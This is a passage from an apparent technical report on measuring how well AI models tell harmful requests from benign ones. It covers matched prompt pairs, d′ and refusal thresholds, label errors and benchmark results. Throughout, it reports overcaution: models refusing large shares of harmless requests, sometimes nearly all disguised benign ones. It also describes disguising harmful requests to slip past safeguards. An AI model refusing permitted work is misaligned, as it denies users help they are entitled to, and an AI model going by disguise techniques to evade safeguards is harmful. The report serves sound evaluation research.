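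Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to chatbot refusals in *XSTest*. The test has 250 safe questions of ten types, 25 of each. Some use a word with two meanings, some use a violent figure of speech, and some ask about violence in a video game. Since a model that helps with everything would get a perfect score on these, the researchers also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by making minimal edits to the safe ones. For example, killing "a Python process" becomes killing "a person". Only six of the types are paired one-to-one. In the other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is the contrast to two safe ones, so XSTest yields 150 pairs and 50 groups of three. *SafetyPairs* (2025) extended the approach to pictures, with more than 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in the feature that makes one unsafe.

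### Building a pair

The evaluator first chooses the fact that determines whether the conduct is wrong, such as whether the bookkeeper took the money. That fact must settle the matter on its own, because a pair is useless if the harmful version still has a plausible innocent reading. HateCheck excludes jokes for this reason, as its interviewees could not agree on which ones were hateful.

The evaluator then changes that fact and as little else as possible. The harmful request might mention "the £30,000 I moved to my own account", and its twin "the £30,000 I moved to our reserve account". To make similar pairs for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) had Claude rewrite requests from 31 public collections as a real person might type them, each with a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. One request asks which home printer prints passable twenty-pound notes,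 and its twin asks the same about stage money.

An edit can also make a sentence longer or clumsier, and a model might react to that instead of the harm. Karne and Balaji (2026) tried to limit this problem in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, which tests the filters that screen instructions to robots. They keep the robot's task the same and change only the stated reason for it. In one harmless version, Maria wants the stove warm before she cooks dinner. In the harmful version, the speaker wants the cat to learn that the stovetop isn't her spot. Two further versions say more openly that the cat will be burned. All the versions are between 37 and 41 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Two language models checked that each version fitted the scene and kept the intended meaning, and 51 of the 75 generated reasons passed.

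Finally, people who did not write the pair should label each version separately, without knowing that it is part of a pair. Anyone who sees both versions can work out which is meant to be harmful, but the model under test sees only one. Karne and Balaji's two annotators did not know which level of explicitness they were reading. They saw harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied it, 100% of the blunt ones and 10% of the harmless controls. The 82% and 10% rates give a d′ of 2.2 for implied harm, so a filter with the same d′ on these instructions would be doing about as well as the annotators.

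Gardner and colleagues usually needed one to three minutes to make each edit by hand, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Language models are faster. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with machine-written benign versions, and keeps a pair if at least two of three model judges accept both labels. When the researchers labelled 15 of the pairs by hand, they agreed with 29 of the 30 labels. This is encouraging, but one error in 30 labels is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

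### Three grades of matching

The loosest matching keeps only the topic the same. JailbreakBench, a public dataset, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same theme. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a signal inside a model that separated harmful prompts from everyday requests better than from these benign counterparts. The signal was probably responding partly to sensitive subjects rather than to harm.

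*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) matches topics more closely. Each pair keeps a political event fixed but changes the request from explanation to advocacy. For example, the benign prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one tells the model to argue that the force's conduct was malicious. The researchers acknowledge that whether a model should refuse the second prompt is a choice for whoever deploys it. These pairs expose a model that refuses to discuss the topic at all. But in the examples printed in the paper, the benign prompt is always a question and the harmful one always a command, so a model could pass by refusing every political command.

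XSTest instead keeps the alarming vocabulary and changes the target. This exposes a model that reacts to the word "kill", but the topic changes along with the target, so a model that had only learned that software is a safe subject would still help kill a Python process and refuse to help kill a person.

The most closely matched cases differ in only one fact. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used such pairs to test language models that check whether an answer cites a document still in force. The documents are internet standards, so the cases involve no wrongdoing, but the pairs have the same structure. The faulty answer cites a standard after a newer one has replaced it. The valid version has the same question and answer, but an earlier date, when the standard was still current. In a pilot run, one model flagged nearly every citation of an old standard,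 regardless of the date.

Wu and Wei build content-moderation pairs by keeping the post the same and changing the rule. The model receives each post once with a clause the post violates and once with a clause it does not, so the model cannot determine the answer from the post alone.

| What the pair shares | Example of the difference | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Explaining a policy or campaigning against it | Refusing the whole topic | Reacting to commands or to words like "advocate" |
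| Alarming vocabulary | Killing a process or a person | Reacting to "kill" | Treating some topics as always safe |
| All facts except one | A date before or after the replacement | Ignoring the deciding fact | Failing on kinds of case that the set leaves out |

A closer match usually brings the distributions of evidence for harmful and benign cases closer together, which lowers d′. A model with a d′ of 3 on same-topic pairs may therefore be no better than one with a d′ of 1.5 on pairs that differ in one fact. The closest pairs aren't always the best, because they test whether a model uses one particular fact it has been given, while real embezzlers and honest bookkeepers differ in many ways at once. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power," meaning that a failure proves something is wrong with the model's judgment near that case, but a pass doesn't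 prove that the judgment is sound.

### Scoring the two members together

The model should meet each version in a separate conversation, for the same reason that annotators should label them separately. There are then four possible outcomes for each pair. Suppose the report's two imaginary models, A and B, each face 100 pairs:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the harmful version | 57 | 68 |
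| Refuses both | 38 | 12 |
| Helps with both | 3 | 17 |
| Refuses only the benign version | 2 | 3 |

These counts give rates of 95% and 40% for A, and 80% and 15% for B. They also show what kind of mistake each model makes. Nearly all of A's failures are pairs in which it refuses both versions.

The simplest pair score is the share of pairs in which the model judges both cases correctly. Gardner and colleagues apply the same measure to whole contrast sets and call it contrast consistency. A scores 57% and B 68%. A model that gives the same response to everything scores zero, and one that answers by coin toss scores 25% on average. The score can be much lower than accuracy. In one of Gardner and colleagues' tasks, judging whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, the model was right on 61.1% of the altered items but got every member right in only 30.1% of the sets.

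The pair score penalises indiscriminate refusal, but it does not separate sensitivity from bias. A and B have almost the same d′, but B has a higher pair score because its threshold is closer to the middle. The harm gap has the same weakness. In matched pairs, it equals the share of pairs the model gets right minus the share it gets backwards (57 − 2 = 55 for A, and 68 − 3 = 65 for B).

A reader also can't calculate the pair score from the two separate rates. B's rates of 80% and 15% are consistent with any pair score from 65% to 80%, depending on how its errors are distributed across the pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues report a refusal rate for each side of 1,539 held-out pairs, so a reader can compute d′ but not how many pairs the model handled correctly.

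If the model produces a score for each case, such as the share of 20 runs in which it refuses, the evaluator can instead check whether the harmful version scores higher than its benign twin. Like the forced choice described earlier, this comparison needs no threshold. It also ignores differences between topics, so it can overstate how well the model separates harmful from benign cases overall. Suppose the model refuses a harmful weapons request 90% of the time and its twin 80% of the time, and a harmful bookkeeping request 30% of the time and its twin 20%. It ranks both pairs correctly. But it refuses the harmless weapons request far more often than the harmful bookkeeping request, so no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and the AUC over all four is only 0.75.

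A ranking within a pair can also reflect a trivial difference. In a check of human raters, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) counts a pair as correctly ordered only if the more harmful prompt scores over 15 points higher. It counts a reversal of over 15 points as a violation and anything in between as marginal. An evaluator could apply a similar margin to a model's refusal rates, so that one extra refusal in 20 runs doesn't count as telling the two cases apart.

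### Testing whether a difference is real

McNemar's test is the standard check on paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the discordant pairs, where the two results differ. If only chance is at work, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. Model A refuses only the harmful version in 57 pairs and only the benign version in 2, a split that chance would almost never produce. This establishes that A refuses harmful requests more often than the matched benign ones, but not that the difference is large enough to be useful. With thousands of pairs, even a difference of two or three percentage points would be statistically significant.

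The test is more informative when an evaluator compares two models, or one model under two conditions, on the same cases. Shah and colleagues gave their judges 24 faulty citations twice, once with only the documents' texts and once with an added record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the faults without the record and 9 with it, and all 14 results that changed went from caught to missed.

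The researchers also calculated the smallest change they could have detected. If n items change result and all change in the same direction, the two-sided probability of this happening by chance is 2 × (½)ⁿ. Five items give p = .063 and six give p = .031, so at least six of the 24 pairs must change, all in one direction, to reach the usual 5% level. If one item changes in the opposite direction, eight must change in the expected one (p = .039). Running several tests raises the number required. When the researchers relabelled the faulty record as an unverified note, Claude Opus 4.5 caught eight more faults and still caught all those it had caught before. This gave p = .008 for that test alone, but .062 after correction for the twelve planned comparisons. A set of 24 pairs can therefore confirm only large changes.

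Shah and colleagues matched each fault with a benign decoy. In a decoy, the answer cites an older standard that a newer one has amended but not replaced, so the citation is correct. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults and flagged 8 of 48 decoys. The difference between the two rates is 79 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 67 to 90 calculated by resampling whole fault-and-decoy pairs. The rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7.

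A flag counted only if the judge gave the right reason for it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate on those answers was therefore zero, but would have been 40% if every objection had counted.

### Word cues that survive the editing

Editing matched pairs may leave traces that let a model tell the harmful and benign cases apart without understanding either. Every pair must differ in some words, but this becomes a problem when the same words keep appearing on the same side.

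The usual check is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. On Karne and Balaji's robot instructions, such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 for implied harm and 1.00 for blunt harm, although it has no knowledge of the things the instructions describe. One reason may be the word "please", which appears in all three harmless controls they print and in none of the nine harmful versions.

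How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is testing. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations) can learn the cue from the training pairs and then use it on the test pairs. Erramilli (2026) warns in *ObserverBench* that a probe may only repeat information already visible in the prompt. An off-the-shelf filter was not trained on the set, so it cannot have learned the set's quirks. Karne and Balaji make this point, and their filters did worse than the word counter on implied harm. But an off-the-shelf filter may still have learned a similar cue from its own training data, if courteous requests there were usually harmless.

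Edits can leave subtler traces too. Kaushik and colleagues trained a language model to tell original reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had edited positive reviews to be negative and negative reviews to be positive, so the traces did not reveal the label. In many safety sets, however, every harmful prompt is an original and every benign one is a rewrite, so a model can tell them apart by detecting the rewriting. Wu and Wei avoid the most obvious form of this problem by having Claude rewrite both the harmful and the benign prompts.

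While writing the pairs, they also track words that appear too often on one side and use those words on the other side in later pairs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a stricter method for an existing collection of 161,430 harmful prompts. A word-based classifier tried to separate them from benign prompts, and in each round the researchers kept the half that it separated least well. The final pool had 13,527 prompts. This filter removes only the cues that this kind of classifier can find. It may also increase the proportion of labelling errors, because a harmless prompt mislabelled "harmful" tends to contain benign-looking words and so pass the filter. The researchers relied on the original labels and did not check each prompt for harm.

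Another safeguard is to keep related cases together when dividing a set into training and test portions. Most of HateCheck's cases come from 460 sentence templates, so a random split would put near-copies of the same sentence in both portions. Holding out whole templates prevents this. Matched pairs also need to stay together. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, expanded JailbreakBench to 300 pairs and divided them into three separate sets of 100, balanced by type of harm and difficulty. But holding out templates doesn't remove a cue that appears in all of them. When Karne and Balaji held out one robot task at a time, the word counter still reached 0.97.

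Any result from matched pairs should come with a lexical baseline, which is the score a classifier gets from word counts alone. If the baseline is near 0.5, word counts do little to separate harmful from benign cases, though a model could still rely on word order, tone or the difference between a question and a command. If the baseline is 0.97, a high score for a trained probe is weak evidence that it detects harm. A low score for an off-the-shelf filter is still informative, because the filter failed even though word counts were enough to separate the cases.

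### Disputed labels

The other main objection is that the labels themselves may be wrong. Suppose a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with how the model responds. The evaluator then observes

H_observed = (1 − e) × H + e × FA

FA_observed = (1 − e) × FA + e × H.

For a model with a true hit rate of .95 and a true false-alarm rate of .05, the effect is large:

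| Wrong labels | Observed hit rate | Observed false-alarm rate | Observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .950 | .050 | 3.29 |
| 5% | .905 | .095 | 2.62 |
| 10% | .860 | .140 | 2.16 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, even a model that makes no mistakes would appear to have a d′ of 3.29. Weaker models lose less. Model A's d′, for example, would fall from 1.90 to about 1.60. Labelling errors therefore make the best models' scores look closer together than they are. They can also inflate a model's score if it makes the same mistakes as the person or system that supplied the labels.

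An error rate of 5% may be optimistic. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that people who relabelled prompts from the widely used WildGuardMix collection agreed with the original label only 72.5% of the time. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that any two of the language models it compared as annotators gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples from another collection, BeaverTails.

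Annotators also have their own thresholds. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 exchanges as harmful and a second marked 103. They may see the same differences between exchanges but use different thresholds for harm. Automated judges have this problem too. According to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning can move the measured rate of harmful replies by more than 20 percentage points.

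Annotators often agree much more on carefully matched sets. Five people labelled each HateCheck case, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases. The researchers dropped the 22 cases that fell short and all others from the same templates, 173 in total. But they had already left out the kinds of speech on which people disagree, so part of this agreement comes from choosing easy cases. Karne and Balaji's annotators, who had to infer a purpose from hints, agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

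Using several annotators reduces careless errors, but it can't settle a real disagreement about what counts as harm, and discarding the disputed cases changes the test. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 replies. Of the replies they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. Another rater then judged the disputed replies and found 57 harmful, which raised the overall share to 23.6%. The disputed replies were more than twice as likely to be harmful as the rest, so a test without them would have left out nearly half of the harmful replies.

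It is better to keep the contested cases and report them separately, with one d′ for the cases on which annotators agree and raw rates for the others. The contested labels may still be wrong. Even Shah and colleagues, who took their labels from the official index of internet standards, had a few doubtful ones. All four judges flagged one decoy in which the newer standard introduces a new version of a protocol while the older standard officially remains in force. Under the index, these flags count as false alarms, but a reader deciding which document to follow might well have agreed with the judges.

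## Benchmark comparisons that include benign requests

XSTest, the set of 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe contrasts described above, was an early standard test for false refusals, but it soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70b already answered nearly all the safe questions properly. Once most models do that, the scores cannot distinguish between them, so XSTest results from 2023 are mainly of historical interest.

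Researchers still use XSTest, but often only its safe questions. López-Ávila and colleagues report how many of the 250 safe questions a model refuses and leave out the unsafe ones, so the hit rate has to come from other prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train their models on the 250 safe questions and also list XSTest among their tests. A low false-refusal rate on questions a model has trained on is weak evidence of how it will respond to new ones.

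### How OR-Bench works

Cui and colleagues wanted a larger and harder test that didn't depend on hand-written questions. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write toxic prompts in ten categories such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound alarming but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A prompt that failed the vote could still be included if an unfiltered model's answer to it looked harmless. This produced 80,000 benign prompts, and the researchers added 600 toxic ones.

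They also picked out about 1,000 "hard" benign prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This selection raises false-alarm rates by design. Claude-2.1 refused 73% of the full benign set and 99.8% of the hard one. The researchers acknowledge that the hard set exaggerates the problem for the Claude models.

The selection may also concentrate labelling errors in the hard set. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed the vote are toxic. That is up to about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard set contains. Since toxic prompts are the kind that several models would refuse, the share of mislabelled prompts in the hard set is probably well above 1.8%.

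### Why the two refusal rates rise together

Across 32 models, those with higher refusal rates on toxic prompts also tended to have higher refusal rates on hard benign prompts (rank correlation 0.89). The table gives both rates for eight of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Refuses toxic | Refuses hard benign | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 (2023) | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43 | −0.90 |
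| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 (2023) | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.71 | −0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 (2024) | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 12.7% | 2.95 | −0.34 |
| Claude-3-opus | 98.1% | 91.0% | 0.73 | −1.71 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.0% | 43.8% | 2.04 | −0.86 |
| Llama-2-70b | 99.7% | 96.0% | 1.00 | −2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.0% | 3.0% | 2.41 | +0.68 |

If all 32 models discriminated equally well and differed only in their threshold, a model with a higher threshold would have lower rates of both kinds. The two rankings would then be identical, and the rank correlation would be exactly 1. The correlation of 0.89 is close to that, but it doesn't establish that developers have only been moving the threshold.

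But a rank correlation is also high when thresholds vary a great deal and sensitivity varies somewhat less. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 both refused 12.7% of the hard benign prompts, but one refused 96.5% of the toxic prompts and the other 62.1%. Two models on the same ROC curve, whatever its shape, would have the same hit rate at the same false-alarm rate, so at least these two must differ in how well they discriminate on this test.

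Models in the same family can differ mainly in their threshold for refusing. Between the first and last releases of GPT-3.5-turbo in the table, the false-alarm rate fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, the hit rate also fell, and d′ barely changed. But from Llama-2-70b to Llama-3.1-70B, both the threshold and d′ rose. The exact d′ values deserve some caution because the hard set is biased against models whose refusals were used to help select it.

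Lu and colleagues observed the same coupling inside single models during training. They trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse over 90% of toxic prompts, but also over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training. A falling threshold for refusal would raise both rates. The researchers attribute the effect to the model processing the two kinds of prompt similarly, so training it to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

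### Results from 2026

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested newer models on freshly generated prompts, which no model could have memorised. "Hit" has a slightly wider meaning here, because it covers harmless replies to harmful prompts as well as refusals. Across the 14 models whose rates the paper reports, the rank correlation between hit rates and false-refusal rates is 0.78.

| Model | Harmful handled safely | Benign refused | d′ | c |
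|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 2.92 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 3.36 | −0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% | 3.33 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 3.32 | +0.12 |
| Claude-4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 3.34 | +0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 3.14 | +1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 2.23 | +0.65 |

Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5, Gemma-3-1B and Claude-4.5 have nearly the same d′ but differ in threshold. Grok 4's d′ is only slightly lower, although it handled far fewer harmful prompts safely. From the first column alone, it would look much worse than GPT-5 and about as good as GPT-4o.

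Gemma-3-1B is a very small model, though, and is unlikely to judge harm as well as GPT-5. Deniz and colleagues built the harmful prompts from a database of AI incidents and the benign ones from Wikipedia, so a model might separate them by style or subject rather than by harm. A weak model may also give a useless answer to a harmful request, which the judge then counts as safe. Matched pairs would help with the first problem, and checking the model's competence would help with the second.

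The choice of harmful prompts can change a result even if the benign ones stay the same. In Weidener and colleagues' biology benchmark, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has a harm gap of 0.064 when the risky prompts concern dangerous organisms but have a legitimate research framing. The gap is 0.889 when the researchers substitute 15 openly harmful requests. Together, the figures show that the model distinguishes openly harmful requests from benign ones but is mostly insensitive to the organism's risk class.

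Saturation can also make a lower threshold for refusal look like worse discrimination. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7 of Claude Opus, the refusal rate on benign biology prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, and the harm gap fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Weidener and colleagues describe this as a loss of discrimination. But both versions refused all of the riskiest prompts, so the hit rate could not rise, and a lower threshold alone would produce the same result. A lower threshold would also make nearly all changes go in the same direction, and 112 of the 113 replies that changed went from help to refusal. To tell a lower threshold from worse judgment, the researchers would need risky prompts that version 4.6 sometimes answered.

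Saturation is a wider problem among older leaderboards. Deniz and colleagues found that Llama3.3-70B handled 93.8% of harmful prompts safely on an existing fixed test set, but only 51.7% of their new prompts. But they selected these prompts because models disagree on them, so the new rates do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Averaging different kinds of test can hide even more. The fixed leaderboard's overall safety score had almost no correlation with the ranking on the new prompts (a rank correlation of −0.016, on a different scale from the 0.89 above). That score combined seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its text contains offensive language. The seven refusal tests alone gave a correlation of 0.670. HELM Safety, another leaderboard, averages XSTest with tests of harmful requests, and its XSTest scores correlated negatively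 with safety on the new prompts (−0.511). A lower threshold for refusing raises scores on harmful requests and reduces scores on benign ones, so an average of the two can stay flat while the model's behaviour changes a great deal.

### Disguised prompts and the missing benign half

People who want a model to help with something harmful sometimes disguise the request by altering the text. Researchers usually test a model's defences by sending it disguised harmful requests and counting the refusals. Zhang and colleagues also disguised benign requests in the same way, as a control. They checked eleven papers on such attacks and found only one that reported how often a model wrongly flagged disguised benign requests.

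The study tested four open models with seven to eight billion parameters on JailbreakBench's 100 pairs. Each request appeared once in plain text and once in an altered format, inside a template stating that the text had been altered. In the table, H and FA are percentages, and d′ includes the log-linear correction.

| Model | Plain: H / FA | Harm gap | d′ | Altered: H / FA | Harm gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
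| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 / 10 | +0.82 | 2.64 | 99 / 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 / 11 | +0.81 | 2.58 | 91 / 30 | +0.61 | 1.83 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 / 16 | +0.79 | 2.58 | 93 / 48 | +0.45 | 1.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 1 | +0.37 | 1.87 | 91 / 63 | +0.28 | 0.99 |

On a test with only disguised harmful requests, all four models would score between 91% and 99%, which would suggest that they are about equally safe. Llama would score highest, although it refused benign requests just as often as harmful ones.

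The researchers simulated how large the gap between the highest and lowest scores of four identical models would be by chance. On disguised harmful requests, this spread was typically 4 points, and it was at most 7 in 95% of the simulations. The actual spread was 8 points, just outside that range. On disguised benign requests, the actual spread was 69 points, compared with a typical chance spread of 10 or less. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers had concluded that chance could explain the 8-point spread because they treated the models' results as independent. All four models answered the same prompts, some of which are harder than others, and accounting for this narrowed the range that chance could explain.

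A lower refusal threshold could explain the drop in Llama's harm gap from 0.82 to 0.00 without any loss in its ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. If Llama kept its plain-text d′ and lowered its threshold until it refused 99% of benign requests, it would refuse practically 100% of harmful ones. It actually refused 99%, a difference of a single prompt. The researchers also leave open whether the format made the two kinds of request look alike or pushed refusals to the ceiling, though honest users are refused in either case.

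Hit rates for Qwen and Tülu hardly moved while their false-alarm rates rose by 19 and 32 points. A change of threshold cannot explain this, so these models discriminated less well in the altered format. Mistral's harm gap fell by an amount small enough to be chance, but its d′ fell from 1.87 to 0.99. The harm gap was already small in plain text because Mistral's threshold there was high. However, the d′ of 1.87 is imprecise because it depends on one false refusal in 100.

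The disguise consists of a template and altered text, and the researchers tested the template separately by putting it around plain text. On Llama, the template alone raised false refusals from 10% to 83% and accounted for 0.67 of the 0.84 loss in the harm gap. On Qwen, it accounted for only 0.02, and nearly all the loss came from the altered text. An evaluator who compared only plain and fully disguised requests would have attributed the loss to the altered text on both models.

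Llama did not collapse totally in another altered format, where it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones. The total collapse is therefore specific to one combination of model and format. The researchers make no claim about larger models, or about whether refusing all disguised text might be sensible given how few honest users send it.

### A training pipeline that the usual score misses

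Zhang and colleagues then tested Tülu 3 after each of three training stages: imitation of good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Its developers have released a version from each stage, and each version received the same 200 requests. The values of d′ and c again include the log-linear correction.

| Stage | Plain: H / FA | Harm gap | d′ | c | Altered: H / FA | Harm gap | d′ | c |
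|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 / 45 | +0.55 | 2.70 | −1.23 | 99 / 79 | +0.20 | 1.38 | −1.49 |
| Preferences | 96 / 17 | +0.79 | 2.64 | −0.38 | 90 / 61 | +0.29 | 0.98 | −0.77 |
| Reinforcement | 96 / 16 | +0.80 | 2.68 | −0.36 | 94 / 48 | +0.46 | 1.57 | −0.73 |

The refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. Only five replies changed, all from refusal to non-refusal (McNemar's test, p = 0.06), so the usual score shows no clear change and, if anything, a slight decline. Over the same stages, the harm gap rose by 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38) because the model stopped refusing 31 in every 100 disguised benign requests.

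The researchers call this a large improvement, and for users it is, but the model may not have learned to tell the requests apart any better. In plain text, d′ is almost the same at the first and last stages, while c moves from −1.23 to −0.36. In the altered format, d′ rises by only 0.19, well within the error for 100 prompts of each kind, while c moves from −1.49 to −0.73. An extreme threshold moving towards the middle would produce these figures, although there are too few prompts to rule out a real gain in judgment.

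The harm gap rose by 0.25 in plain text and by almost exactly as much in the altered format. The altered format therefore reduced the gap by about the same amount in the finished model (0.34) as in the first version (0.35).

### How replies become refusals

All these rates depend on how a person, or more often a program, decides whether a reply is a refusal. The cheapest method is to search for stock phrases. Cui and colleagues looked for openings such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and on samples from two models the results differed from GPT-4's judgments by 2.4% and 1.2%. Phrase matching can miss refusals in which a model calls a question toxic and then offers a safer alternative, so they used GPT-4 for the hard and toxic prompts. It can also count a helpful answer as a refusal, because their list includes "It's important to note", which might well begin such an answer.

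Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching program with a panel of three model judges on 150 replies. The two methods agreed on 97.3%, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed. An error rate that small has little effect on a comparison between models that refuse 80% and 10% of prompts, but it matters more when the best models all have false-refusal rates of 3% or 4%.

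Zhang and colleagues tried a model judge that labels each reply as a successful attack or not. It labeled 61% to 70% of replies to plain benign requests as successful attacks, though those requests contained no attack. On harmful requests, the attack-success rate it reported matched the share of replies that were not refusals to within a percentage point. The judge was detecting whether the model had refused, so the researchers discarded all their attack-success figures.

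Their refusal judge was sound on ordinary text, but its instructions counted a reply that merely repeats the request as a refusal, and a confused model often repeats disguised text. Two other models checked a sample and classed 63% and 49% of the supposed refusals as repetition or irrelevance. The researchers therefore recalculated each harm gap without the repeated text and rejected results that changed too much. The main altered format passed this check on all four models.

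Missing data can also bias a score. In López-Ávila and colleagues' evaluation, if the judge's output lacks the expected phrase, the program records the reply as a non-refusal and doesn't log the failure. This makes a model look more permissive than it is on harmful prompts and more helpful than it is on benign ones.

### Partial answers and safe completions

Some replies, such as partial help or a clarifying question, don't fit either "refused" or "helped", however good the judge. On the riskiest biology prompts, Weidener and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused or deflected 17.0% of the time, helped in part 64.3% of the time and helped fully 16.2% of the time. Its hit rate is 17% if partial help counts as helping, and about 81% if it counts as refusing.

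*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that developers should stop training models to choose between refusal and compliance. It gives the example of a request for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously. It responded to the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise, rather than to the danger of the answer.

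They propose to train on the safety of the output instead. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A dangerous reply gets no credit, however useful it is, and a blunt refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful. A model can do better by giving general information without the dangerous details, or by refusing and suggesting a legitimate alternative. Yuan and colleagues call these replies safe completions.

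The researchers compared GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion version as safe and 87% of those from the other. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

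This is a good argument against using refusal as the only goal of training. Evaluators can still measure hit rates and false-alarm rates, though, by applying a threshold to a graded score. Yuan and colleagues themselves used a threshold. Their reviewers rated safety from 0 to 3, and they counted 2 and 3 as safe.

Suppose a model gives the embezzling and the honest bookkeepers no help, general information, partial help or full help. In 100 harmful cases the numbers are 50, 30, 15 and 5, and in 100 benign cases they are 5, 10, 25 and 60. The evaluator can then draw the line in three places:

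| What counts as withholding help | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |
| No help or general information | 80% | 15% | 1.88 |
| Anything less than full help | 95% | 40% | 1.90 |

The last two rows match the rates of models B and A from the earlier examples. A single model can produce either pair of rates, depending on the evaluator's cutoff, so reporting all three points avoids an arbitrary choice of cutoff. Connecting the points with straight lines gives a rough ROC curve with an area of 0.88 under it.

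Across all 19 models in Weidener and colleagues' study, the refusal rate was 20.0% on benign prompts and 41.8% on the riskiest ones, which gives a d′ of 0.63. Counting hedged and partial answers as refusals raises the rates to 38.0% and 55.3%, but lowers d′ to 0.44 because models hedged slightly more often on benign prompts than on the riskiest ones. These pooled d′ values are only a rough guide, since the models have very different refusal thresholds.

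A single scale of helpfulness ignores what kind of help the model gives. Advice on how to confess to the trustees might help the embezzler a great deal without hiding the theft. An evaluator would do better to grade how much of the dangerous content a reply supplies separately from any other help. Some newer methods avoid part of the problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique that makes refusals more constructive without moving the boundary between refusing and helping, so the usual rates still apply.

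Safe completions also change what counts as a good score. If a model cannot tell an embezzler from an honest bookkeeper, it can give both the same general explanation of reconciliation. Its d′ on that pair would be zero, but under OpenAI's approach, both replies would count as successes as long as they were safe and reasonably useful. This limits the harm the model does when its judgment fails, but it gives the honest bookkeeper less help than she could have had.

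## Experiments that change the instructions or the context

To find out what an operator would gain by rewriting a model's instructions, researchers keep the model and the requests the same and change only the text around the requests. They then check whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. A comparison between two models can't show this because the models differ in many ways at once.

### Eight kinds of system prompt

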